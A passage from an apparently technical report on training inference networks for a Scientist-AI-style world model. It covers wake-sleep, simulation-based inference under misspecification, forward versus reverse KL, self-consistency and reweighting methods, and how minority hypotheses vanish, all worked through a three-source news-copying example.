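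Zhang and colleagues then tried simulated cases. They first used an already trained model to generate all the data, so the inference network's target was exactly right. Networks that could draw fresh cases from the model did better than one limited to 10,000 fixed images. With real images, where the model was imperfect, an equal mixture of real and simulated cases did better than either alone.

A standard measure of compression on new images improved modestly, from 0.200 to 0.187 bits per dimension for black-and-white digits and from 4.592 to 4.572 for small color photographs. The measure is also biased toward networks trained with reverse KL, so it doesn't show whether they kept explanations with a small share of the posterior. Because the mixture used the model's posterior as its target throughout, this is still a fairly clean test of where the training cases should come from.

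For the photographs, images generated from the prior could be blurry or invalid, so Zhang and colleagues based their simulated cases on real photographs. They used the inference network to infer hidden values from those photographs, then generated new images from the values.

### What real text has to supply

An unlimited supply of simulated text contains no new information about the world. If the world model assumes that sources are always independent, it can generate a billion articles with no copies among them, and the sampler will still learn to return 98.5% for three assertions.

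If the world model mistakes copied news stories for independent ones, adding real articles to the sampler's training cases doesn't correct the mistake as long as the same world model supplies the target answers. The sampler just learns to explain real copied stories as independent. Real text and measurements are the system's only evidence about the world, but real text can correct this mistake only by changing the world model. For example, if articles agree more often than independent reporting would predict, the world model should assign a lower probability to the theory that they are independent.

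Real cases do help with a different problem, when the world model is right about a text but the sampler has hardly seen anything like it. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a model simple enough to have an exact posterior. The model draws ten hidden numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, then adds noise to produce the observations. A sampler trained only on simulations gave wrong answers with almost complete certainty once the observations were centred on 2.

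Mishra and colleagues added a second training signal that uses observations with no known answers. By Bayes' rule, dividing an explanation's joint score by its posterior probability gives the probability of the observation, whichever explanation one chooses. In the three-source example, 0.128 divided by 33.7% is 0.38, and so is 0.050 divided by 13.2%. If the sampler's probabilities give different results for different explanations, some of those probabilities must be wrong, and training can reduce the differences without anyone knowing the hidden facts.

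With 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3, the sampler stayed accurate there and farther out. In some tests, just four real observations made a large difference. Mishra and colleagues also prove that the best possible sampler under this combined training is the exact posterior, wherever the extra observations come from. A corpus full of popular myths could therefore serve as training cases without making the myths the targets. The corpus affects which texts the sampler handles well, but the world model still determines the right answer for each.

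The proof requires the ratio to be the same for every explanation that has some posterior probability. In practice, Mishra and colleagues compare only explanations that the sampler itself proposes, so an explanation it never proposes would not be checked. The method also needs a world model that can compute how probable a real text is under each explanation, which is easy for bell curves but much harder for news articles.

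### Starting from a pretrained network

Even with the right cases and targets, a sampler needs initial parameters. These can be random or come from a language model already trained on a large body of ordinary text. The second choice reintroduces the training described in the left-hand column of the table, since next-token training on real text produced those parameters.

Starting the sampler from a pretrained network has practical advantages. A sampler that returns explanations in English would need a lot of simulated text to learn the language from scratch. That text would have to come from a world model that writes realistic English, which must itself first be trained on real text. Pretraining also covers text about hoaxes, wire services and corrections, so a pretrained network can propose explanations that a new network might take a long time to find.

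The pretrained sampler also starts with biases from text prediction. After three reports of a popular myth, its initial estimate of the probability that the myth is true may be closer to 95.0%, the probability that the next source will repeat it, than to the world model's answer of 41.2%. Fine-tuning against the world model should correct this error on the texts it covers. The error may remain on other texts, and readers can't easily detect it from a fluent explanation.

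Bengio and colleagues' caution about meaning is another reason for their rule against starting the Predictor from a pretrained language model. When the data only weakly establish what a factual statement means, they want the Predictor to be uncertain or to abstain. A pretrained network could answer fluently anyway, because it has already learned how to use the words.

Bengio and colleagues argue that leaving out pretraining needn't reduce ability much. The contextualized records keep everything in the original text and add information about who said it, so the same architecture and computing power should be able to learn language from them. The evidence for this is that existing language models learned successfully from text without those labels. The argument is reasonable, but Bengio and colleagues don't test it, and they describe it as an engineering requirement.

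Language models may also return as a standard of comparison. When asked at the November 2025 talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meanings of hidden variables would drift. He suggested testing whether those meanings match a normal language model's answers. Such tests would catch a variable that had come to mean something bizarre, but would be less likely to catch one in which "X is true" had come to mean "people say X" if the comparison model had the same fault.

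Experiments can partly show how strong these habits are in current models. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models for a kind of consistency that Scientist AI training is meant to produce. In the three-source example, the probability that the claim is true should equal the weighted average over the two copying possibilities: 65.8% × 80% + 34.2% × 98.5% = 86.3%. Potash gave models records such as the past accuracy of several sources, then asked for each of these quantities in a separate conversation so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

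GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly consistent, with direct answers that differed from the average by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were less consistent, and remained so when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate. So a network that began as a text predictor can learn to handle uncertain sources coherently, at least after the further training these models received and with several hundred tokens of reasoning per answer.

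But a consistent model can still be inaccurate. A model that is certain the sources are independent computes 100% × 98.5% = 98.5%, which is perfectly consistent but far too high. The two best models missed the exact probabilities by an average of 0.34 and 0.38 in log-odds, enough to turn 86.3% into roughly 82% or 90%. They solved the fully specified synthetic problems almost exactly, so most of the error came from harder problems, including those that describe a source only in words such as "usually". None of the problems required the models to judge whether the sources had copied one another.

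The rule against pretraining is stated only for the Predictor, not for the Explainer, which proposes the hidden statements. Pretraining the Explainer seems less risky because the Predictor still evaluates its proposals, but the Predictor can't evaluate an explanation that the Explainer never proposes. If ordinary text rarely mentions that a report was copied, an Explainer that starts from a language model may rarely propose that explanation.

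## Training on cases the model invents: the sleep phase

In the three-source example, the sources copy one origin in half of the claims that the world model simulates. The sampler trains on these claims in the sleep phase, so copying appears among its target answers at the rate given by the world model's prior, even though ordinary text rarely mentions copying.

### The wake-sleep algorithm

Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995), in *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, introduced the sleep phase as one half of a larger procedure. They used a small network of on-off units arranged in layers, with the data in the bottom layer and its hidden causes in the layers above. Two sets of connections link the layers. The generative connections run downward and produce data from hidden causes, so they act as the world model. The recognition connections run upward and guess hidden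 causes from data, so they act as the sampler. Training alternates between two phases:

1. In the wake phase, the network receives a real example, such as an image of a handwritten digit. The recognition connections draw hidden causes for it, and training adjusts the generative connections to make those causes more likely to produce that example.
2. In the sleep phase, the generative connections run on their own. They draw hidden causes at the top and work down to an invented example, which Hinton and colleagues call a fantasy. Training then adjusts the recognition connections to give a higher probability to the causes that actually produced it.

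The sleep phase changes only the sampler, so an engineer can also use it alone, with a world model that is already finished.

Hinton and colleagues show why the sampler should learn a distribution over explanations of each example rather than only the best one. They count the bits needed to describe an example to somebody else. If two explanations each take 4 bits and the sender uses them equally often, the net length is only 3 bits, because the choice between them can carry one bit of other information. In the three-source example, the best explanation (the claim is true and the sources copied) takes 2.3 bits by itself. Using all four explanations in proportion to their posterior probabilities takes 1.4 bits, so keeping the minority hypotheses gives a shorter description.

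### What 10,000 simulated claims teach

Suppose the world model simulates 10,000 cases, each with one claim. On average, all three sources assert the claim in 3,800 of them. These consist of 1,280 true claims with independent sources, 2,000 true claims with copying, 500 false claims with copying and 20 false claims with independent sources. So the claim is false in 520 of the 3,800 cases, or 13.7%.

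The sampler receives only the three assertions, and training scores it with log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the facts the world model drew. If it always gives "false" a probability of 13.7%, its average loss on whether a claim is true is 0.58 bits. The loss rises to 0.92 bits at 1% and 1.36 bits at 0.1%. Every further tenfold cut adds about 0.45 bits, and at zero the first false claim makes the loss infinite.

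Hinton and colleagues' update rule reaches the same answer in small steps. After each fantasy, it changes a connection in proportion to the difference between what happened and the probability the sampler gave it. If the sampler gives probability q that a claim is false, each false claim raises q in proportion to 1 − q, and each true claim lowers it in proportion to q. The increases and decreases balance when 520 × (1 − q) = 3,280 × q, which again gives 13.7%.

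The same 10,000 claims include about 1,200 that exactly two sources assert, and 240 of those are false, so the network learns to give such claims a 20% probability of being false. Training only requires running the world model forward, from facts to text, without computing a posterior for either text.

### Why this minimizes forward KL

The counting argument works for any world model. The average loss over simulated cases is

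Σ p(z, x) × [−log q(z | x)], summed over every text x and explanation z.

Since p(z, x) = p(x) p(z | x), the cases can be grouped by text. Adding and subtracting log p(z | x) within each group splits the loss into two parts:

Σ p(x) × [H(x) + KL(p(z | x) ‖ q(z | x))], summed over every text x.

H(x) is the entropy of the posterior, which measures how uncertain the hidden facts remain given the text. It is 1.44 bits for the three assertions, and changing the sampler doesn't affect it. Training can therefore lower the loss only by lowering the second part, the forward KL between the posterior and the sampler. This KL reaches zero when the sampler matches the posterior on every text the world model can produce.

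This objective strongly penalizes dropping minority hypotheses. Suppose a collapsed sampler keeps only the two explanations in which the claim is true, and gives them probabilities of 0.39 and 0.61. Those probabilities are in the right proportion to each other, but the sampler's forward KL is infinite because the claim is false in 13.7% of the simulated cases and the sampler gives the false explanations zero probability.

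The factor p(x) weights the KL for each text by how often the world model produces that text, so an error on a text it almost never produces adds almost nothing to the loss.

### When the sampler answers each question separately

Many networks can't represent every distribution over explanations. Hinton and colleagues' recognition network, for example, chose each unit's value independently of the others in its layer. A comparable sampler for the three-source example would choose separately whether the claim is true and whether the sources copied, then combine the two answers.

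The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log loss trains the two answers separately. One converges to 520/3,800, the fraction of claims that are false, and the other to 1,300/3,800, the fraction that have independent sources. Multiplying the two answers gives the last column.

| Explanation | Simulated claims | Posterior | Sampler with separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, independent | 1,280 | 33.7% | 29.5% |
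| False, independent | 20 | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| True, copied | 2,000 | 52.6% | 56.8% |
| False, copied | 500 | 13.2% | 9.0% |

The probability that the claim is false is still exactly 13.7%, but the sampler divides it wrongly among the rows. It gives "false, independent" about nine times the probability it should, because it can't represent that three independent sources would rarely all be wrong. This is typical of forward KL. When the sampler can't match the posterior, it tends to cover every explanation and give too much probability to some very unlikely ones.

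A guardrail that checks only whether the claim is false would not reveal the error. But if somebody phones the three newsrooms and learns that they worked independently, keeping only the sampler's explanations in which they did so still gives a 13.7% chance that the claim is false, when the correct figure is now 1.5%. If the newsrooms instead admit to copying, the sampler again gives 13.7%, but the correct figure is 20%, so the error makes the claim look more reliable than it is.

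The remedy is a sampler that makes its choices in order, so that each can depend on the ones before. Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, tested this on images of handwritten digits. With one hidden layer of 200 units, an inference network of this kind reduced the information needed to describe a new image from 103.1 to 95.0 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with the same simple type of generating model in both cases. With three such layers, the reduction was smaller, from 90.1 to 88.9 nats.

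A sampler that writes explanations in English already works this way, because each word can depend on the previous ones. If it writes "the sources were independent" first, it can then make "the claim is false" much less likely. It still has to learn this dependence from examples, and only 20 of the 10,000 simulated claims are false but asserted by all three independent sources.

### Simulated text and real text

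Hinton and colleagues also identified the method's main weakness. The sampler should be good at explaining real data, but the sleep phase trains it on simulated cases, which look quite different from real data early in training. Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal, in which the world model matches reality exactly and simulated cases are as good as an unlimited supply of real ones. No world model is likely to come close to this ideal for ordinary text.

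To see what can go wrong, suppose the running example has forty outlets that could report a claim. As before, the world model allows the outlets to be either all independent or all copies of one origin. In reality, there are two news agencies that decide independently, and twenty outlets copy each one. Exactly one agency asserts the claim 32% of the time, so real text often has exactly twenty assertions out of forty. The world model can produce this split only when all forty outlets decide independently, and it does so in about one in 120,000 simulated claims.

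The exact posterior for such a text is wrong about copying, because it assigns probability 1 to the outlets being independent. It gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, which happens to be right. But if a sampler trained on 10,000 simulated claims, this split probably never appeared among them. An error of 10 bits on this split would add less than 0.0001 bits to the sampler's average loss, so training does almost nothing to move its answer toward 50%. The answer depends instead on how the network generalizes from other texts and on its initial parameters. If the initial parameters came from a language model, the sampler could return something close to the assertion-truth shortcut, even though none of its target answers contained that mistake.

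### What happened with scientific simulators

Scientists have tested this kind of training extensively under the name simulation-based inference. A simulator generates data from hidden quantities, such as the infection rate in an epidemic or the masses of two colliding black holes, and a network learns to infer those quantities from the data. The most common version, neural posterior estimation, is the sleep phase with a fixed world model.

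Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, found problems even when the simulator was exactly right. They ran seven benchmarks, from a toy problem to gravitational waves, training on 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. They measured each trained network's coverage, or how often a region that should contain the true value with, say, 90% probability actually does. For amortized methods, they used at least 5,000 new simulated cases per measurement.

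Every method was overconfident on at least one benchmark, meaning its regions contained the true value too rarely. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but running many didn't guarantee good coverage. Amortized networks generally did better than methods that approximate one posterior at a time. Averaging five separately trained networks gave higher coverage than a typical single network, although some averages were still overconfident.

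The running example suggests why small training sets produce overconfidence. Forward KL penalizes a sampler for missing an explanation only if that explanation appears in training. If a sampler is trained on ten cases with three assertions, there is a 23% chance that the claim is true in all of them, and log loss would then push it toward treating such claims as never false. Even with 100 such cases, there is a 59% chance that none is both false and independent. Similar texts may fill the gap, because the network shares its parameters across them, but rarer explanations still run short of examples first.

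Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence, because a scientist who wrongly rules out a value may stop investigating it. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) revisits the study and treats avoiding overconfidence as a more realistic goal than an exact posterior. The argument is even stronger for a guardrail, because overconfidence may let a dangerous procedure through, while underconfidence blocks a safe one. But Hermans and colleagues point out that a network with perfect coverage can still be useless, because one that ignores the data and returns the prior is not overconfident on average.

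*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) examines cases where the simulator is wrong. In the simplest experiment, the simulator drew 100 numbers from a bell curve with an unknown centre and a standard deviation of 1, and reported their mean and standard deviation. Three kinds of neural method recovered the centre well from such data. When the data also contained noise with a standard deviation of 2, which the simulator didn't allow for, all three methods were badly wrong, and two gave ranges for the centre that didn't overlap. Retraining with a different random seed changed the error unpredictably, so nobody could have corrected for it in advance.

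They repeated the test on three models with known posteriors, using 50 observations at each of five levels of mismatch. One mismatch was a burst of market volatility that a financial simulator hadn't included. Accuracy generally fell as the mismatch grew, and individual networks became more erratic. Averaging several networks and using a training method designed to improve generalization each helped in most settings, but neither prevented failure in all of them. An older method, which keeps the simulations that most resemble the data and doesn't use a neural network to extrapolate, performed well on two of the three models.

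Testing on more simulated data would usually have missed these failures because, as Cannon and colleagues explain, the networks go wrong on data that the simulator rarely produces.

These experiments compared the networks with the model's own posterior, so they separate the sampler's errors from the simulator's. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same comparison using Markov chain Monte Carlo, the slow search that starts afresh for each dataset. The network and the search gave nearly identical posteriors when the simulator was right, but they disagreed considerably when it was wrong.

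Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) explain in *BayesFlow 2*, a paper on software for this kind of inference, that the slow search, if it converges, returns the posterior of the assumed model, however poor that model is, whereas a network can drift away from that posterior on unfamiliar data. The network's answer may then not follow from Bayes' rule under the model. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) calls the slow search's result wrong but interpretable, because with enough data it settles on the parameters that bring the model closest to the truth. An engineer can look for the cause of such an error in the world model. If the error comes instead from the network's extrapolation, the world model may contain nothing that explains it.

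So a sampler trained only on the world model's own cases can add errors of its own, except on texts that the world model produces often enough and that the sampler has the capacity to learn. The simulators in these experiments had few hidden quantities and no language, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be for text. A network that reads news may generalize better than one that reads two summary numbers, but simulated and real text can also differ in far more ways.

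### Changing the target, or checking the answer

Many of the newer methods make the inference less sensitive to data that the simulator can't explain. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) divides them into methods that remove misleading features before the data reach the network, methods that replace Bayes' rule with a version less sensitive to misfit, and methods that explicitly model the error between simulation and reality. In *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022) tested an early robust method on several artificial mismatches. It did well where ordinary neural posterior estimation gave erratic results. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) combines a modified Bayes' rule with a network that needs no retraining for new data, and proves that outliers have a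 limited effect on the inference.

Limiting the effect of outliers makes sense for a faulty sensor but could be harmful with testimony. For example, when only two of the three sources assert the claim, the third source's silence rules out copying. Discarding the silent source as an outlier would raise the probability of copying from 0% to 60%, and the probability that the claim is true from 80% to 86%. An unusual report may be the most informative one, and its rarity alone isn't enough for a robust method to identify it as such.

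Mishra and colleagues' self-consistency loss does not change the target. For each explanation of a text, it divides the joint score by the sampler's probability. The loss is the variance of the logarithm of this ratio across explanations. The ratios for the three assertions are as follows.

| Explanation | Exact posterior | Sampler with separate answers | Collapsed sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, independent | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
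| False, independent | 0.38 | 0.04 | never drawn |
| True, copied | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| False, copied | 0.38 | 0.56 | never drawn |

The loss penalizes the sampler with separate answers, especially when it draws "false, independent". But the collapsed sampler gets a perfect score. Its two ratios are equal because it kept its two explanations in the right proportion, and it never draws the other two. Both ratios are 0.33 when they should be 0.38, but the loss depends only on whether they agree.

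Mishra and colleagues mention drawing the explanations from the prior instead, which would include the missing rows here. They used the sampler's own draws in all their experiments because they expected explanations to which the sampler assigns high probability to make the largest contributions to the loss. With millions of possible explanations, most draws from the prior would be irrelevant to the text.

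The full method adds this loss to the ordinary sleep-phase loss, which penalizes the sampler for missing explanations of simulated text. The combination is therefore weakest on real texts that the world model rarely simulates. If the sampler has already lost an explanation for such a text, it could keep missing it.

The self-consistency loss still improved results on real data. Mishra and colleagues modelled yearly changes in air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States. They trained a network on 1,024 simulations and applied the self-consistency loss to real data from eight of the countries. This combined method agreed closely with a long run of the slow search for all but one country, while a network trained on simulations alone was highly inaccurate for many. They also tested the method on a model of a neuron's electrical activity, with seven hidden quantities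 and recordings of 200 time steps. On 1,000 simulated recordings from outside the usual training range, the combined method's predictions were less biased in almost every case.

For the air passengers, a formula provides the joint scores. If a second network must estimate how probable the data are under each explanation, the loss helps less, and on its own it can train both networks to give wrong answers. For example, the sampler could return the prior for every text while the second network assigned every text the same probability under every explanation. The two networks would be consistent with each other but would have learned nothing from what the sources said. Mishra and colleagues prevent this by also training both networks on simulated cases.

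### Reweighted wake-sleep

Bornschein and Bengio took a different approach to real data, keeping forward KL as the objective. The posterior for a real example is unknown, so they drew several explanations from the sampler and used the world model to correct their proportions:

1. Take a real text x and draw K explanations from the sampler.
2. Give each explanation the importance weight p(z, x) / q(z | x), its joint score divided by the probability the sampler gave it.
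3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the sampler to make each explanation more probable, in proportion to its weight.

The more rarely the sampler draws an explanation relative to its posterior probability, the larger the weight that explanation gets. With many draws, the weighted explanations approach the posterior, so the step approximately minimizes forward KL on real text. The method also uses the weights to train the world model. K has to be greater than 1 because a single draw always has a weight of 1 after step 3, so training would have no tendency to move the sampler toward the posterior.

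Bornschein and Bengio compared ways of training the inference network for a three-hidden-layer model of handwritten digits. They used five draws per image and scored each model by the average log probability it gave to new images, where higher is better.

| How the inference network trained | Average log probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| Not at all | −171.4 |
| Simulated images only (sleep phase) | −93.4 |
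| Real images with importance weights | −92.8 |
| Both | −91.9 |

Both methods were far better than leaving the network untrained, and combining them usually worked best in the other experiments too. The further gain from real images was small, perhaps because the generating model was trained at the same time and the images it invented came to resemble the real digits. The scores measure how well the whole system describes images, so they don't show whether the inference network kept explanations with low posterior probability.

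In the three-source example, suppose the sampler draws "false, copied" only 1% of the time instead of the correct 13.2%. Its weight is then 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, while the two explanations in which the claim is true have weights of about 0.33. With five draws per step, 95% of steps include no explanation in which the claim is false. When the false explanation appears once, it takes 79% of the total weight. Averaged over many steps, it gets 3.9%, which is enough to raise its probability from 1%, but progress is slow and very uneven. With 100 draws, the average is 11.9%, much closer to the correct 13.2%.

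Longer explanations make this worse, because the sampler's errors multiply. If an explanation contains 50 hidden facts and the sampler's probability for each is too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the weights typically vary by a factor of about 18 in either direction. With 200 facts, the factor is about 300. Among five draws, one will often carry nearly all the weight, so the step teaches the sampler to imitate that draw. The other explanations lose probability even when they deserve a substantial share, and an objective that should keep probability on minority hypotheses starts to behave like a search for the single best explanation.

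Bornschein and Bengio note that a mismatch between the sampler and the posterior makes their estimates more variable, but five draws were generally enough for models of small images. Mishra and colleagues, however, say that applying importance weights to a network trained only on simulations often fails because the network's posterior can be too far from the exact one. They expect the correction to work better after self-consistency training has brought the two closer.

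Drawing more samples cannot help if the sampler has lost an explanation completely. The collapsed sampler's two explanations have equal importance weights, because the weights are the ratios that the self-consistency loss compares. The reweighted step therefore leaves the sampler unchanged on average, and it keeps returning "true" for the real text. A sleep phase that simulates similar texts can restore the missing explanations, but only if the world model produces such texts often enough for the sampler to learn from them.

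## Training on real text with reverse KL, and how minority hypotheses disappear

The sleep phase does little for real texts that the world model rarely simulates, such as the twenty-twenty split among forty outlets. An engineer can instead train the sampler on the real texts, using the world model to score the explanations the sampler proposes. This training minimizes reverse KL and doesn't require knowing the true hidden facts.

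### The evidence lower bound

Reverse KL measures the distance from the sampler to the posterior, which nobody can compute for ordinary text. A quantity called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, gets around this. Kim and colleagues derive it from the identity behind the self-consistency loss, that an explanation's joint score divided by its posterior probability is always p(x). Multiplying and dividing by the sampler's probability and taking logarithms gives

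log p(x) = log [p(z, x) / q(z | x)] + log [q(z | x) / p(z | x)].

This holds for every explanation, so it also holds on average over the sampler's draws. The average of the first term is the ELBO, and the average of the second is the reverse KL:

log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q‖p).

KL is never negative, so the ELBO is never above log p(x). If the world model is fixed, log p(x) is constant, so raising the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. Computing the ELBO requires only joint scores and the sampler's probabilities.

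For the three assertions, log p(x) is ln 0.38, or −0.968 nats. A sampler that gives each explanation 25% has an ELBO of −1.833 nats, so its reverse KL is 0.865 nats. The exact posterior has an ELBO of −0.968 nats, equal to log p(x).

The real text is only an input here, since the joint scores all come from the world model.

Zhang and colleagues show what happens when one averages the ELBO over a whole corpus. One part measures how well the world model fits the corpus, and another is the average reverse KL at the corpus's texts. With a frozen world model, only the reverse KL can change. So the twenty-twenty split now gets as much weight as it has in reality, and training moves the sampler toward the world model's answer of 50%. (Zhang and colleagues also tried reverse KL on simulated images, so choosing this divergence doesn't commit anyone to real cases.)

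Reverse KL is infinite if the sampler gives any probability to an explanation that the world model rules out. If all forty outlets had copied one origin, they could not have split, so a single draw of "copied" has a joint score of zero and an infinite loss. To avoid this, the world model can include a small error rate, so that a copying outlet occasionally misses a story.

### Gradients for discrete hidden facts

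To raise the ELBO, we need to know how a small change in the sampler's parameters would affect it. When the hidden fact is a number drawn from a normal distribution, we can calculate this through the draw. Each draw is the mean plus random noise, so a small change in the mean moves the draw slightly, and we can calculate how that changes the joint score. This method fails when the hidden fact is whether a claim is true, because the draw has only two possible values. A small change in the probability of "true" nearly always leaves the draw unchanged and very occasionally flips it, so the gradient computed through the draw is zero almost everywhere.

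The usual alternative is the score-function estimator, the policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning. It draws an explanation, treats log [p(z, x) / q(z | x)] as the reward, and changes the explanation's probability in proportion to that reward. The updates are correct on average but very noisy. For the sampler that gives each explanation 25%, the reward is −0.22 for "true, copied" and −4.83 for "false, independent". Both are negative, so a single draw lowers the probability of whatever the sampler drew, even the best explanation. "True, copied" becomes more probable only when the updates are averaged over many draws. Subtracting the mean reward of a group of draws reduces the noise, but Kim and colleagues warn that a single draw per text is often not enough.

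Gumbel-Softmax instead replaces each yes-or-no choice with a blend, say 90% true and 10% false, and sharpens the blend as training proceeds. The gradients become smooth, but they are gradients of a slightly different objective, and their noise grows without limit as the blend approaches a real choice. The world model also has to score blends. The four-row table could do this, but it is hard to see how a world model that reads explanations in English could score a source that is 60% a copy.

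### What leaving out an explanation costs

Suppose a sampler leaves out explanations whose posterior probabilities add up to e, and keeps the rest in the right proportions. Each explanation it keeps then has probability p/(1 − e), so log(q/p) is the same for every draw, and the reverse KL is

KL(q‖p) = −ln(1 − e).

No other sampler limited to the same explanations can do better. The collapsed sampler leaves out both explanations in which the claim is false, so e is 13.7% and its ELBO is 0.147 nats lower, at −1.115 instead of −0.968. Its forward KL, by contrast, is infinite.

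| Posterior share left out | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.051 |
| 13.7% (the collapsed sampler) | 0.147 |
| 47.4% (everything except "true, copied") | 0.642 |
| 99% | 4.605 |

Reverse KL always penalizes a sampler for leaving out possible outcomes. If those outcomes have total probability e, the penalty is roughly e when e is small, and it stays finite even if the sampler leaves out nearly everything. People often describe the effect more strongly. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, says that under reverse KL a model "can collapse to a single mode without penalty", because an outcome the model gives zero probability adds nothing to the sum. But the missing probability moves to other outcomes, and those do add to the sum.

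An engineer would have trouble noticing a loss of 0.147 nats, because they can see the ELBO but don't know the log p(x) it falls short of. For a long article, log p(x) may run to thousands of nats and vary between articles by far more than the ELBO drops when a hypothesis is lost.

Small losses also add up. If an article makes twenty unrelated claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, leaving out the false version of one claim adds 0.051 nats to the reverse KL, and leaving out all twenty adds 1.03. The whole article is then true in every sample, although under the exact posterior there is a 64% chance that at least one claim is false.

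### A sampler too simple for the posterior

Losing an explanation may raise the reverse KL only slightly, but this doesn't explain why training would lose it, since the exact posterior always has a lower reverse KL. One possible reason is that the sampler can't represent the exact posterior, as with the sampler that has separate answers for truth and copying. Under forward KL, that sampler at least got the total probability of "false" right, at 13.7%, but under reverse KL it gets this wrong too.

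Let t be its probability that the claim is true and c its probability that the sources copied. If the sources copied, the odds that the claim is true are 0.200 to 0.050, or 4 to 1. If they were independent, the odds are 0.128 to 0.002, or 64 to 1. For a given c, the reverse KL is lowest when the log-odds of t are the average of these two:

ln [t / (1 − t)] = c × ln 4 + (1 − c) × ln 64.

The odds of copying are 0.200 to 0.128, or 1.5625 to 1, if the claim is true, and 0.050 to 0.002, or 25 to 1, if it is false. So for a given t,

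ln [c / (1 − c)] = t × ln 1.5625 + (1 − t) × ln 25.

Starting from the prior, c = 50%, one can apply the two formulas in turn until the answers stop changing.

| Round | Odds that the claim is true | Claim is false | Sources copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 to 1 | 5.9% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 10.6 to 1 | 8.6% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 10.1 to 1 | 9.0% | 66.7% |
| Settled | 10.1 to 1 | 9.0% | 66.8% |

In this example, every starting point leads to the same answer. The sampler labels the claim false 9.0% of the time, and it gives "false, copied" a probability of 6.0% instead of 13.2%. With a threshold of 10%, a guardrail that used the sampler would allow a procedure that it would block if it used the exact posterior.

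The error comes from averaging log-odds, whereas the exact calculation averages probabilities. On the log-odds scale, the near-certainty of the independent case has much more influence. More training won't help, because reverse KL is lower for the 9.0% version (0.059 nats) than for the forward-KL version with the correct 13.7% (0.072 nats).

A sampler that makes its choices in order can represent all four rows. Its reverse KL reaches zero only at the exact posterior, so full optimization would restore "false, copied" to 13.2%. But the sampler has to match the posterior for many texts with one set of parameters. Kim and colleagues separate the approximation gap, caused by a family of distributions that is too simple, from the amortization gap, caused by using one network for every text. They cite experiments on images in which both were substantial. Adjusting the sampler's answer for a few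 further steps on each new text can reduce the amortization gap, but it loses some of the speed that made a network attractive.

### Starting near one explanation

Even a sampler that can represent the posterior may take a very long time to learn it. In the table below, the sampler's probabilities are already in the right proportions within the true explanations and within the false ones, and only the total it gives to "false" varies. The pull is how fast gradient descent with an exact gradient would raise the log-odds of "false".

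| Sampler's probability of "false" | Reverse KL (nats) | Pull under reverse KL | Pull under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.110 | 0.027 | 0.127 |
| 0.01% | 0.146 | 0.0007 | 0.137 |
| 0.0001% | 0.147 | 0.00001 | 0.137 |

Reverse KL averages over the sampler's own draws, so an explanation affects training only as often as the sampler draws it. As the explanation becomes rarer, the gradient that would restore it weakens, and at a probability of exactly zero there is none. While the explanation is rare but still possible, the loss slopes toward the exact posterior, so training isn't permanently stuck, but the slope is almost flat. Simpler samplers can get permanently stuck. For example, a single bell curve fitted to a posterior with two separate peaks may settle on whichever peak it started near.

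A sampler that starts from a pretrained language model may initially give "false, copied" a probability of 0.01% or less. At probabilities that low, the pull is less than a thirtieth of what it is at 1%.

### Too few draws

The pulls in the table are averages over all possible draws, but real training uses only a handful of draws per text. With 16 draws and "false" at 0.1%, 98.4% of groups contain no explanation in which the claim is false. If training subtracts the group's mean reward, these groups produce no update in this example, because all their explanations have the same reward. The whole correction then comes from about one group in 63. If the probability of "false" is one in a million, a run of 10,000 groups has an 85% chance of never drawing it.

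Using few draws doesn't bias the gradient, but it concentrates an already weak correction in rare, large steps. Many training programs cap the size of each step for stability, which would weaken these corrections further. A few unlucky updates may also push a hypothesis that had adequate probability down to a level from which it recovers slowly.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, prove something similar for language models that learn from problems with several correct solutions. As one kind of solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing among the draws and its expected contribution to the gradient go to zero. Training on explanations that the sampler didn't draw itself could break this loop, and trajectory balance allows it.

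### The dispute over mode collapse in language models

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its outputs. With language models, engineers often subtract a penalty of β times the reverse KL to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The best possible policy then gives each output a probability proportional to

reference(z) × exp(reward(z) / β).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL to this target. The ELBO is the special case where the reference is the prior p(z), the reward is ln p(x | z) and β is 1, which makes the target exactly the posterior. The sampler may therefore fail in the same ways as language models.

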